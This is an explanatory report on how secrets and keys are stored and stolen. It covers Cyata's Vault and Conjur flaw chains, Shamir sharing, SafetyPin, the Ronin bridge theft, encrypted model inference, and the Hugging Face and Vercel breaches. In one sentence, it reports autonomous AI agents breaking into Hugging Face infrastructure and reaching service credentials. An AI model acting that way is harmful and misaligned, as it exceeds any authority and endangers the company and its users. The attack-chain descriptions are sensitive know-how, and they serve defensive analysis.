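Root privileges allow every operation in Vault. Administrators are not supposed to be able to grant them, and even creating a root token normally takes several people who hold key shares. But the code that blocked administrators from assigning the root policy handled names differently from the code that later applied policies, so one administrator could gain root privileges alone. Cyata describes this step as silent. HashiCorp's bulletin on the flaw, *HCSEC-2025-13* (2025), notes that the audit log would show the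 root policy in the affected user's requests. A company could therefore detect the intrusion, but only if someone checked the log or had set up an alert.

The flaw with the highest score had been in Vault for nine years and combined two ordinary features. Vault's audit log can write files to the server, and its plugin system runs programs stored there. An administrator who could configure the log could use it to write their own code to the server, then run that code as a plugin. Cyata calls this the first publicly reported case of remote code execution (running one's own programs on a server from another machine) in Vault.

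Cyata also tested what an intruder could do after taking over the server. Deleting one file that holds an essential key made all the data unreadable, even to administrators, so an intruder could demand a ransom without encrypting anything. A company with a separate backup of the storage could probably recover. In Vault's paid edition, the researchers found a way to keep using the store without leaving entries in the audit log.

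### How serious the Vault flaws were

In Cyata's own list, only six of the 14 flaws in the two products have a CVSS score of at least 7.0, where the "high" band begins, though Cyata advertised all 14 as "high-severity". Two of the six are in Vault.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) puts more weight on what an intruder needed beforehand. It says a "privileged Vault operator" could use the code execution flaw, but only if the company had set up a plugin folder. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates the same flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" for similar reasons.

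This is accurate for each flaw alone, but it understates what an attacker could do by combining them. An intruder who had broken into a minor program could use its certificate key to impersonate a machine with administrator rights, then gain root privileges and take over the server. The attack did not require a dishonest or careless administrator, but it worked only if the company used the vulnerable certificate mode and had given a machine administrator rights through its identity. Many companies presumably do neither.

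According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-22* (2025), Vault 1.20.2 fixes eight of the nine flaws, as do versions 1.19.8, 1.18.13 and 1.16.24 of the paid edition. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-21* (2025) listed one of the two username flaws as still waiting for a fix on 6 August 2025, the day the findings became public, although Cyata says that HashiCorp had patched everything before then. HashiCorp considered this flaw low-risk, and it reveals only which accounts exist.

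### How an outsider could log in to Conjur

The flaws in Conjur were worse because an intruder did not need an account. In *Exploiting a full chain of trust flaws*, Porat (2025) describes how Cyata went from no access to running code on the server.

The weak point was a feature meant to solve the bootstrap problem. It lets a program running on AWS log in to Conjur without a stored password by sending a request signed with its AWS credentials. Conjur passes the request to an AWS identity service, which checks the signature and returns the program's identity. Conjur then logs the program in under that identity.

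AWS runs this identity service at several regional addresses. Conjur chose which one to contact using information in the login request, which it did not check properly. An attacker without an AWS account could therefore make Conjur contact their own server, which would confirm any identity they chose. AWS's own check was sound but could be bypassed this way. In the UNC6426 theft, by contrast, GitHub's confirmation of the stolen account was genuine.

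This login alone did not give control of the server. But Conjur stores people, machines, groups and policies in one database table, and in several places it did not check which of these a request referred to. Cyata's team got Conjur to treat one kind of object as another, which let them create new objects and eventually run code on the server. The server decrypts secrets for its clients, so the encryption in its database no longer protected those secrets at that point.

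Porat emphasises that the attack used default behaviour. However, it worked only where AWS login was switched on. The researchers based their test on the example configuration in CyberArk's documentation.

CyberArk rated two of the five flaws critical, two high and one medium in a notice quoted on a security mailing list by Solar Designer (2025) in *Five new CVEs published for Cyberark Conjur OSS*. The second critical flaw was another way to bypass the AWS login, but it worked only if a network device was misconfigured. CyberArk fixed the open-source product in version 1.22.1. The Hacker News' *CyberArk and HashiCorp Flaws Enable Remote Vault Takeover Without Credentials* (2025) lists 13.5.1 and 13.6.1 as the fixed versions of the commercial product. CyberArk published its notice on 15 July, so customers had three weeks to update before Cyata released the details.

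### Known attacks and later flaws

Neither Cyata nor the two vendors reported a real attack that used these flaws. CISA marked exploitation as "none" in MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via Plugin Catalog Abuse* (2025), the official record of Vault's code execution flaw, and in MITRE's *Vault Root Namespace Operator May Elevate Token Privileges* (2025). Both entries date from 1 August 2025, the day HashiCorp published the flaws, so they don't cover attacks that began after the details became public.

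The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, since an intruder who controls the server can also interfere with its logs. Cyata recommends sending log entries straight to a separate, tamper-resistant system, which would at least keep the entries from before the takeover. Those entries may show how the intruder got in. Cyata also offers a free tool that searches Vault and Conjur installations for signs of a break-in.

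Researchers have continued to find flaws in Vault. In October 2025, HashiCorp published a security bulletin on a flaw in how Vault handled cached data, which could let attackers bypass its AWS login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HashiCorp security advisory (AV25-701)* (2025) urged users to install the updates that HashiCorp released that month.

In July 2026 HashiCorp announced a gap in its 2025 fix. Part of the fix was meant to stop the audit log from writing into the plugin folder, but an older setting bypassed the check (*HCSEC-2026-16*, 2026). Companies that updated promptly in 2025 therefore lacked part of the protection for eleven months. HashiCorp does not say that the gap made code execution possible again. Another part of the fix, which turned off a risky logging option by default, was still in place.

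HashiCorp published four more Vault bulletins on 7 October 2026. One, according to its title, covers a new route to code execution through plugin entries restored from a backup snapshot. The continuing disclosures are probably due in part to the attention that the 2025 findings attracted, and a product whose flaws become public is not necessarily weaker than one that nobody examines. Still, a company that relies on Vault should plan for the possibility that someone will take over a server.

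### Which features limit the damage

Vault customers can divide their secrets among separate clusters or, in the paid edition, among namespaces, which are isolated areas within one installation that have their own users and administrators. They can also write narrow policies and have Vault create credentials on demand. How much each measure helps depends on what the intruder controls.

| Measure | One program's token | An administrator of one area | The running server |
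|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | Protects the other clusters | Protects the other clusters | Protects the other clusters |
| Namespaces | Protects the other namespaces | Protects the other namespaces, barring flaws | No protection |
| Narrow policies | Limits what the intruder can read | Little protection, as administrators can change policies | No protection |
| On-demand credentials | Stolen credentials soon expire | Little protection if the administrator can issue more | No protection, as the intruder can issue more |

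Separate clusters are the only measure here that still works after a takeover, because each cluster has its own keys and machines. Companies can easily weaken this separation by accident. If two clusters use the same KMS permission for auto-unseal, an intruder on one server may be able to decrypt the other cluster's root key, and would then need only a copy of its storage to read its secrets. Sharing administrators between clusters causes the same problem as in the earlier example of ten stores.

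Clusters that run the same software have the same flaws. An intruder needed administrator rights on each Vault cluster to use the code execution flaw there. The Conjur attack needed no rights, so an intruder could have repeated it on every installation that was reachable over the network and accepted AWS logins. Splitting Conjur into ten installations would have done little good unless the company also restricted who could connect to each one, which Cyata recommends anyway. Every extra cluster also adds servers to unseal and update.

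Namespaces cost less to run and did help in 2025. Exploiting the two most serious Vault flaws required permissions in the root namespace, the top level of an installation. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Vault Dedicated, gives customers an administrative namespace below that level, and HashiCorp says neither flaw could be exploited there. Companies that run Vault themselves can also keep routine administration out of the root namespace.

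All namespaces share one server and one encryption key, and some of their data is stored together. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-27* (2026) describes a flaw that let a user in one namespace permanently delete identities in another, because the server stored all identities together and skipped a check before deleting them. One of the October 2026 bulletins concerns policies that mistakenly applied across namespaces. Namespaces are useful for keeping departments apart, but two groups of secrets that must never leak together should be in separate clusters.

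Narrow policies matter most when an intruder steals one program's token, which is the most common case. If the chatbot's token can read only one path, the thief gets only one API key. This protection relies on the server interpreting each policy as its author intended, which has not always happened. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5006* (2026) describes a flaw in policies that insert a user's identity into a path. A user who could alter that identity could reach paths the policy was not meant to cover. IBM's *Vault vulnerable to LIST authorization bypass via trailing-slash strip* describes another flaw, which let some users list the names of entries that a rule had put off limits but did not reveal the secrets themselves.

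HashiCorp warns in its hardening advice that removing a user's account does not necessarily cancel tokens already issued to that user. Staff responding to a break-in therefore have to revoke the tokens as well.

### Credentials created on demand

An on-demand credential, which HashiCorp calls a dynamic secret, doesn't exist until a program requests it. When a program needs to read a database, for example, Vault can create a new database account for that program and give it the password. Vault attaches a lease, a time limit that the program can renew, and revokes the credential if the lease runs out.

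Giving each program its own short-lived credentials has several advantages over having fifty programs share a fixed password. A stolen credential soon stops working, and staff can cancel one program's access without disturbing the others. The log also shows which program received each credential, so staff can trace misuse to its source. But an intruder who remains inside a program can keep requesting new credentials, so the short lifetime only limits misuse after the intruder loses access.

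A thief with a storage credential that lasts one hour could still copy 4.5 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. That may be enough for a complete set of model weights.

To create database accounts, Vault needs a powerful account of its own on the database, and it keeps that account's credential in its encrypted storage. An intruder who takes over the Vault server gets this credential and can use it to issue new ones, which is the worst of the four losses described earlier. The intruder could also create database accounts without going through Vault, which would then have no lease for them and would never revoke them.

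A company can reduce this risk by giving Vault's account as few rights as possible on each database. If Vault can create only accounts that read one set of tables, an intruder who controls Vault can't use it to create a database administrator account. The database enforces that limit, so it holds even if the Vault server is compromised.

Sealing Vault in an emergency stops it from issuing anything, but also from revoking expired leases. On-demand database accounts that rely on Vault to remove them keep working until someone unseals the server or deletes them in the database. Staff therefore need a way to cancel these accounts, and Vault's own account, without using Vault.

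## Keys split among several holders: the SafetyPin design and the Ronin theft

Vault splits its unseal key among several people, but once three of them enter their shares, one server can decrypt everything. Other systems require several holders to cooperate each time someone recovers data or moves money. SafetyPin, a research design for phone backups, spreads each user's key across security devices that an attacker cannot identify. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, released money only when five of nine approvers signed, but in March 2022 an intruder got all five signatures by breaking into one company.

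### Shamir's secret sharing

A fire or a disk failure can destroy the only copy of a key, but each extra copy is one more that a thief could steal. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to reduce both risks. The owner divides the secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. Doing the same with padlocks is impractical. Letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet, but no fewer, would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

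The simplest case of Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To split a secret among three holders so that any two can rebuild it, the owner picks a random line whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, 11 in this example.

1. The secret is 7. The owner picks the slope 3 at random, so the line is y = 7 + 3x.
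2. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16. Their remainders after division by 11 are 10, 2 and 5, and these are the three shares.
3. Holders 1 and 2 later combine their shares, 10 and 2. The slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which counts as 3 because −8 + 11 = 3. Going one step back from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

From its own share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. A secret of 0 fits a slope of 10, a secret of 1 fits a slope of 9, and so on, up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives holder 1 no reason to prefer one secret over another. A faster computer doesn't help, because holder 1 has no way to test a guess.

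Without the remainders, holder 2's share would be 13, the secret plus twice the slope, so holder 2 would learn that the secret is odd.

Higher thresholds use curves. Three points determine a parabola, for example, so a 3-of-5 split can use a random parabola. The owner can then lose two shares and still rebuild the secret from the other three, and a thief who has read two of those three learns nothing about it. For a real 256-bit key, the prime has to be larger than any possible key.

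The owner can also issue new shares without changing the secret, by picking a new line through the same point. With a slope of 6, the shares for the secret 7 become 2, 8 and 3. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and now steals holder 2's new share, 8, calculates the secret as 1 instead of 7. If the holders delete their old shares, regular replacement forces a thief to collect enough shares before the next change, but it doesn't protect the secret from a thief who already has enough.

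### Three ways to require several holders

Systems that need "three of five" holders can work in different ways, which affects what an intruder can steal from a single machine.

One way to use a split key is to rebuild it whenever someone needs it. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Executives carry cards with one share each, and a signing machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Between uses the machine contains nothing secret. But someone who has tampered with the machine can copy the key the next time three executives insert their cards, and can then sign cheques without them.

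Threshold cryptography avoids this by never rebuilding the key. The parties jointly compute an operation such as signing or decryption while the key stays divided among them (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). The US standards agency NIST has asked researchers to submit such schemes.

The shares from the earlier example show how this is possible. Holders 1 and 2 can rebuild the secret as 2 × share 1 − share 2. Suppose they need to multiply the secret by 5, which gives 35, or a remainder of 2 after division by 11. Holder 1 calculates 10 × 5 = 50, which leaves a remainder of 6, and holder 2 calculates 2 × 5 = 10. Anyone can then combine these results as 2 × 6 − 10 = 2, the right answer, without seeing either share. Multiplication would be unsafe in practice, because anyone could divide the result by 5 to find the secret. Real schemes use operations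 that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.

NIST's call also covers key generation. Holders can create a key jointly, so that no machine has the whole key even at the start. The results are interchangeable with ordinary ones, so a program can check a signature the same way whether one party or several produced it. The process is still at an early stage. NIST scheduled its third round of preview talks for 30 September to 13 October 2026, and full submissions come later. According to ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a conference announcement, the process is meant to produce a public body of reference material.

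The remaining way is a multi-signature system, which gives each holder their own complete key and acts only when it has received enough signatures. It needs no special mathematics, and one holder's key can be replaced without changing the others. But signatures can only authorise an action, not decrypt a file, so something else has to hold the decryption key and check the signatures before using it.

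None of this helps much with API keys, since a company that splits one into shares has to rebuild it before every use.

### How SafetyPin hides the holders

Phone makers want customers to be able to restore an encrypted backup with the short PIN that unlocks the phone. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so a thief with the equipment assumed in the LastPass example could try all of them in one minute, even with 600,000 rounds per guess.

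Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières explain in *SafetyPin* (2020) that Apple, Google and Signal rely on hardware security modules (HSMs) that limit the number of PIN guesses. The phone typically encrypts its backup key so that any one of five HSMs can recover it. This protects customers against hardware failures, but compromising a single HSM can expose millions of backup keys. If an employee steals an HSM, outsiders may mistake the theft for a hardware failure.

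SafetyPin spreads trust over thousands of HSMs. To make a backup, the phone encrypts the data with a random key and splits this key into 40 Shamir shares, any 20 of which can rebuild it. It then hashes the PIN with a random salt and public information such as the username. The hash selects 40 of the provider's HSMs, and the phone encrypts one share for each. The encrypted shares do not reveal which HSMs can open them, so an attacker without the PIN doesn't know which ones to attack.

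To restore the backup, the customer types the PIN on a new phone, which uses it to identify the same 40 HSMs and asks each to decrypt its share. The phone never sends the PIN, and a wrong PIN leads it to the wrong HSMs, which can't decrypt the shares. Once the phone has the shares, it rebuilds the key itself. Having the whole key on one device is less of a weakness here than it was for the signing machine, because the phone's owner is entitled to all the data the key protects.

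Each HSM responds only if the recovery attempt appears in a shared log, which limits each user to one attempt or a small number, such as five. The provider stores the log, and the HSMs check random parts of it, so the provider can't secretly erase an attempt and allow another guess. Users can also read the log to see whether someone else has tried to restore their backup.

Someone who watches the network during a restore can see which HSMs the phone contacts. Each HSM therefore destroys its ability to decrypt that backup after handing over its share. An attacker who breaks into all the HSMs afterwards learns nothing about the data, but one who breaks in during the restore can still recover it.

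### What SafetyPin tolerates and costs

Dauterman and colleagues configured SafetyPin to withstand the compromise of one HSM in 16, or about 194 of 3,100. They chose this fraction partly because large companies have more than 16 data centres, so an attacker could take over a whole centre without exceeding the limit.

If an attacker compromises 194 HSMs at random, a user's set of 40 will contain two or three of them on average, and the attacker needs 20. The chance of getting 20 is about 3 in 100 trillion, so even among a billion users the attacker would almost certainly be unable to read any backup. An attacker who targets one person can do better, because the salt is public and the attacker can use it to work out which 40 HSMs belong to any PIN. Breaking into 20 of those 40 is enough to test that PIN, so 194 HSMs allow about nine guesses without any entry in the log. Nine guesses have about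 a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen six-digit PIN, but many people choose PINs that are easy to guess.

The researchers tested the design on 100 SoloKeys, small security devices that cost $20 each. Recovering a key from 40 of them took 1.01 seconds, not counting the time to download and decrypt the backup. Making a backup added 0.37 seconds. A real user would wait several minutes, because the HSMs update the log only about every ten minutes. The prototype also did not encrypt the connection between the phone and the HSMs. The researchers estimate that encryption would add 0.3 seconds.

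From these tests, the SafetyPin paper projects that a billion recoveries a year would take about 3,100 SoloKeys, costing roughly $60,000. That is 50 to 100 times as many HSMs as existing systems need. SoloKeys also offer little protection against someone who measures their power use or timing. With professional HSMs, a system that tolerates 50 compromised devices would need 800 of them, at a cost of $14.8 million. That is only about 2.5% of the estimated $600 million a year for storing the backups.

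SafetyPin still has weaknesses. An attacker who controls the data centre during a restore learns a salted hash of the PIN and can guess the PIN offline, which matters because many people keep using the same one. The design also depends on phones having the HSMs' genuine public keys. Finally, the estimate of 3 in 100 trillion assumes that HSMs are compromised independently. If all 3,100 ran the same software, one remotely exploitable flaw might expose all of them.

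### The Ronin theft

Sky Mavis built the Ronin network for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved cryptocurrency between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger network, through a service called a bridge. Nine computers called validators approved these transfers, and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. In this multi-signature system, each validator had its own key, so there was no shared key to rebuild.

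In two transactions on 23 March 2022, an intruder used five validators' signatures to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a stablecoin. Fortune (2022) valued the stolen funds at around $622 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

Ronin's *Back to Building*, the operator's post-mortem, explains how the intruder got the signatures. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The intruder tricked a Sky Mavis employee, used that person's access to get into the company's systems, and from there reached all four validators, which left only one more signature to obtain.

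The fifth signature came from the validator of Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, the intruder used a Sky Mavis server to get Axie DAO's signature. Compromising Sky Mavis's systems was therefore enough, although splitting the keys was supposed to force a thief to compromise at least two organisations.

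The operator, Sky Mavis, noticed the theft only on 29 March, six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Tracking alone might not have saved the money, since two transactions emptied the bridge. Holding large withdrawals until a person approved them could have saved it, and Sky Mavis planned such a limit for the rebuilt bridge.

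Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, says that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network. A higher threshold would have let a few slow machines hold up withdrawals. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight. It also replaced its own validators and planned to increase the total number of validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100.

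### Independent and shared failures

If each of n holders has the same chance p of falling to an intruder, and the holders fall independently, the chance that at least k of them fall is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. Suppose any three of five holders can use a key, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to about 0.12%. A single holder with the whole key would have a 5% chance, so splitting the key this way makes theft about 40 times less likely.

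If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a shared failure that exposes all five holders together, like the shared administrator account in the example of ten stores, the total chance of theft rises to 2% + 98% × 0.12%, or about 2.1%. That is 18 times as high as before. Adding holders barely helps, because a system that needs five of nine has a 0.003% chance of theft with independent failures but still a 2% chance with the shared failure.

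The same method gives a rough picture of Ronin. The figures in the table are also illustrative and assume that each organisation has a 5% chance of a break-in each year and that an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems controls all its validators.

| Arrangement of nine validators | Signatures needed | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate organisations | 5 | 0.003% |
| Sky Mavis runs four, five others run one each | 5 | 1.1% |
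| The same, and Sky Mavis can also obtain Axie DAO's signature | 5 | 5% |
| The same, and Sky Mavis can also obtain Axie DAO's signature | 8 | 0.002% |

With the leftover permission in place, the bridge was no safer than if Sky Mavis had held a single key. Ronin's updates after the theft gave the small number of validators as the root cause. Judging by the table, who controlled them mattered more. If one company ran ten of 21 validators and a withdrawal needed 11 signatures, the chance of theft would be 2.2%, twice as high as with four of nine.

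Raising the threshold to eight would have helped a great deal even if nobody had noticed the old permission, but it makes the bridge less reliable. If each validator is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are out about 7% of the time, which stops the bridge. With a threshold of five, outages would hardly ever stop it.

### Splitting model weights or their key

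A developer could apply Shamir's method directly to model weights by cutting the file into small blocks and splitting each one. But every share is as large as the secret, so five shares of a 2-terabyte file would take up 10 terabytes. The developer would also have to gather three shares, 6 terabytes in all, each time a server loaded the model.

Encrypting the file and splitting only the key takes much less storage than splitting the file itself. Five shares of a 32-byte key take up about 160 bytes, and the encrypted file stays at 2 terabytes. A thief who copies the file and two shares of the key can't read the weights.

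This protection ends when the holders rebuild the key, because the server then has the key and, soon afterwards, the decrypted weights. Threshold decryption would keep the holders' long-term key divided, but the server would still get the decrypted weights. Splitting the key therefore works best for copies that nobody is using, such as backups and old versions of a model. For these, it has much the same effect as requiring two people to approve access.

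Splitting the key is less useful for weights that serve customers, because the developer will probably want the holders' machines to answer requests for the key automatically. An intruder who takes over the server can then get the key, as with Vault's auto-unseal. To prevent this, each holder's machine would have to check independently whether the request is legitimate. If the machines all rely on the same login system, compromising that system could defeat every check.

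### Running a model without assembling its weights

In principle, the weights can stay divided even while the model runs. Multi-party computation extends the idea behind threshold cryptography to whole programs. Each server works on its own shares, and together they produce the answer. The servers can add divided numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. Some steps in a language model, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, take many exchanges. These exchanges make the computation extremely slow.

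Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar models under cryptographic protection. The largest model any of them ran with full conventional protection had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). That has been the record since 2024, while leading public models have more than a trillion parameters.

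Das and colleagues also projected the resources larger models would need. The table lists the time per token for three of the systems that use multi-party computation.

| System | Parties | 7 to 13 billion parameters, measured | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two, plus one that supplies random data | 23 to 38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
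| BumbleBee | Two | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An ordinary server produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds. At the projected speeds, a 200-token answer from a model that size would take more than six hours with SIGMA and almost four days with PUMA. SIGMA's times exclude preparation. For a model this size, the supplier would have to send about 1.4 terabytes of random data for each run, which would take 20 minutes on the network that Das and colleagues assume.

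These figures are more useful for judging the scale of the overhead than for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. The PUMA figure, for example, is the extra time for a second token after the system has processed the prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model under multi-party computation.

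Recent improvements are small compared with the gap. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a system about a quarter more efficient than SIGMA on BERT-large, a model with only about a third of a billion parameters. Even with the same gain, a 70-billion-parameter model would take well over a minute per token.

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that much of this research aims to hide customers' prompts from the company that runs the model and to hide the weights from customers. When a customer and a company compute together this way, the company's server can still hold the complete weights, and an intruder there can copy them. Protecting the weights from such an intruder requires a design like PUMA's, which divides them among several servers.

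Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the rules and only tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. An intruder who has taken over a server can break those rules, and systems that guard against this are even slower. The parties must also be separate and share no administrator account.

The usual alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. A TEE works on decrypted weights, so its users must trust the hardware. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites tests in which a TEE slowed a program down by less than 7%, while Das and colleagues estimate that cryptographic methods make a 70-billion-parameter model 1,000 to 100,000 times more expensive to run.

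## Secrets kept by hosting platforms: Hugging Face in 2024 and Vercel in 2026

Splitting keys among several holders does little to protect API keys, which many companies store with a hosting platform, a business that runs customers' programs on its own servers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, hosts small applications called Spaces. Vercel hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a toolkit for building them. Both companies store secrets for many customers and must be able to decrypt them. In 2024 Hugging Face suspected that an intruder had read some of its customers' secrets, and in 2026 Vercel confirmed that an intruder had read some of its customers' secrets.

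### How a platform passes a secret to a program

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Suppose the company with the support chatbot uses a hosting platform instead of running its own secret store. Its API key would then take this route:

1. An engineer opens the project's settings page and saves the API key under a name such as MODEL_API_KEY.
2. The platform encrypts the value and writes it to a database.
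3. When the chatbot starts, the platform decrypts the value and puts it in the chatbot's environment, the list of names and values that the operating system gives to each new program.
4. The chatbot looks up the name and uses the value to call its model provider.

This keeps the key out of the source code, and the engineer can save a different key under the same name for testing. But any other program the chatbot starts will normally inherit a copy of the whole list.

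After the 2026 breach, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that the company stores all customers' environment variables "fully encrypted at rest", according to the security training organisation SANS. Encryption at rest protects data while they are stored on a disk, but it does not stop an intruder who takes over an account or service with permission to request decrypted values. The platform decrypts the values for the intruder, just as it would for an engineer who opened the settings page.

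LastPass leaves decryption to its customers' devices. A platform that restarts programs unattended can't do this, because it must decrypt their secrets without a customer present, but it can restrict which of its own systems and staff can obtain the decrypted values.

### Hugging Face's disclosure of May 2024

Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and "suspicions" that the intruder could have read some of the secrets stored there. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that users keep both tokens and API keys in these secrets. One Space might therefore hold a token for its owner's Hugging Face account and an API key from another AI company.

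Hugging Face revoked a number of its own tokens that were among the exposed secrets and emailed the affected users. It could not revoke other companies' keys and could only recommend that users replace them. The disclosure mentions emails only to users whose tokens had been revoked, so someone who stored only another company's key in a Space may have had to learn of the danger from the news.

Hugging Face did not say how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted or how the company had encrypted the secrets until then. The number of affected users was also unconfirmed, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. The company was still investigating, which may explain some of the gaps, but without these details it is hard to judge which of its security changes would have helped most.

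One of these changes was the use of a KMS for Spaces secrets. If the intruder had copied a database, the values would have stayed unreadable unless the intruder could also call the KMS. A KMS would have helped less against an intruder who controlled the service that starts Spaces, because that service must be able to request decryption. Even then, a log of decryption requests might have shown which secrets the intruder read, and Hugging Face could have listed them for users instead of reporting only that it suspected access.

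The company also abolished organisation tokens, a change it says made activity easier to trace and audit. When an organisation shares one token, nobody can tell from a log entry which member or program used it. Cancelling a shared token also interrupts everyone who relies on it, so staff have a reason to put off replacing it. Separate tokens would not have prevented the theft, but they would have made it easier to find misuse and stop it without disrupting other work.

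Fine-grained tokens would probably have limited the damage most. The older "classic" tokens give general permission to read or write, whereas a fine-grained token reaches only what its owner chooses. Suppose a researcher who can read 30 private models publishes a demonstration that needs only one. A thief who finds a classic read token in the demonstration's secrets can download all 30, while a token restricted to one model exposes only that model. Limiting access matters especially for model weights because nobody can revoke a stolen copy.

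Hugging Face had made fine-grained tokens the default, but existing classic tokens remained in use. It planned to retire classic tokens once fine-grained tokens had all the same capabilities. Until then, users who ignored the advice to switch kept their broad tokens. The company also expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, which gives a thief less time to use one.

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and reached several service credentials, including some for cloud and cluster access, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company revoked and replaced them.

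### How an intruder reached Vercel's customers

Vercel (2026) traces its breach to Context.ai, a small supplier whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The tool connected to users' Google work accounts through OAuth, which lets people authorise an application to act for them by giving it a token instead of their password. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* points out that such tokens bypass multi-factor authentication and often carry more permissions than necessary. It traces the breach back one step further, to someone who downloaded software containing malware.

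The intruder used the access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, then used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems and could "enumerate and decrypt" customers' non-sensitive environment variables. "Non-sensitive" is only the name of a storage class, and Vercel said the exposed values might include API keys, database credentials and signing keys.

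According to Vercel, the intruder used accounts and systems that already had access and did not need to break any encryption. Vercel judged the intruder "highly sophisticated", partly because they knew its products' APIs well. It advised customers to turn on multi-factor authentication, which is sensible in general but would not have protected their variables here, because the intruder came in through an employee's account.

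Vercel published its first notice on 19 April 2026 and told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials immediately. It then widened its log search, including records of when environment variables were read, and found a small number of additional victims. It also found a few customer accounts that seemed to have been compromised separately, not through Vercel. It gave no figures for either group and closed the incident on 16 October. Hugging Face might have been able to use read records in the same way in 2024 if its new KMS log had already been in place.

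The bulletin does not say when the intrusion started. Trend Micro, a security company, estimates that it began around June 2024, which would be 22 months before Vercel disclosed it. If that is right, customers can't assume a key is safe because they replaced it in, say, 2025. They would need to know when the intruder read the variables, not only when Vercel noticed the intrusion.

Vercel warned customers that deleting a project or an account would not be enough to make exposed keys safe. Deletion removes the platform's copy of an API key, but the provider that issued the key still accepts it from anyone who has it. A customer who deletes the project first may also lose the easiest record of which keys to replace.

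### Ordinary and sensitive variables

Before the breach, Vercel had two classes of environment variable. They differed in who could see a saved value and what the customer had to do to get the stricter one.

| | Ordinary variable | Sensitive variable |
|---|---|---|
| Form on disk | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Value visible after saving | Yes, to anyone with access to the project | No, not even to the person who saved it |
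| Available to the customer's program | Yes | Yes |
| How a customer chose it before the breach | Did nothing | Ticked a box |
| Available for development settings before the breach | Yes | No |
| Reported as read in the breach | Yes, for some customers | No |

Trend Micro says that Vercel did not encrypt the ordinary variables at rest, which contradicts Rauch's statement and Vercel's original announcement of the stricter class. That announcement, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, says that Vercel encrypts all environment variables. Vercel's version is more likely, since its bulletin also describes the intruder decrypting the values. It made no difference to the affected customers, because the intruder could read the variables either way.

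People can set values in the stricter class, called sensitive variables, but can't read them back. Vercel supplies these values to the customer's builds and running programs without displaying them in its dashboard. An intruder who uses an employee's access to look up settings therefore gets at most a sensitive variable's name. Vercel has not explained how it separates the two classes internally, so it is unclear how close the intruder came to the sensitive values. According to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Vercel said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed them. The final version of the bulletin omits this statement but still reports only the theft of non-sensitive variables.

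The software company Trunk replaced every credential it had stored with Vercel, sensitive or not, according to its *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026). That was more than Vercel asked for, but it was a reasonable choice for anyone with few enough keys. Finding no evidence that a key was stolen doesn't prove it is safe, and replacing a key usually causes much less trouble than leaving a stolen one active.

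Even with write-only storage, the systems that start customers' programs must be able to decrypt sensitive values, so an intruder who controlled those systems could read the values. Someone who can deploy new code to a customer's project can also have that code read the project's secrets, which is a good reason to follow Vercel's advice to check recent deployments for anything unexpected.

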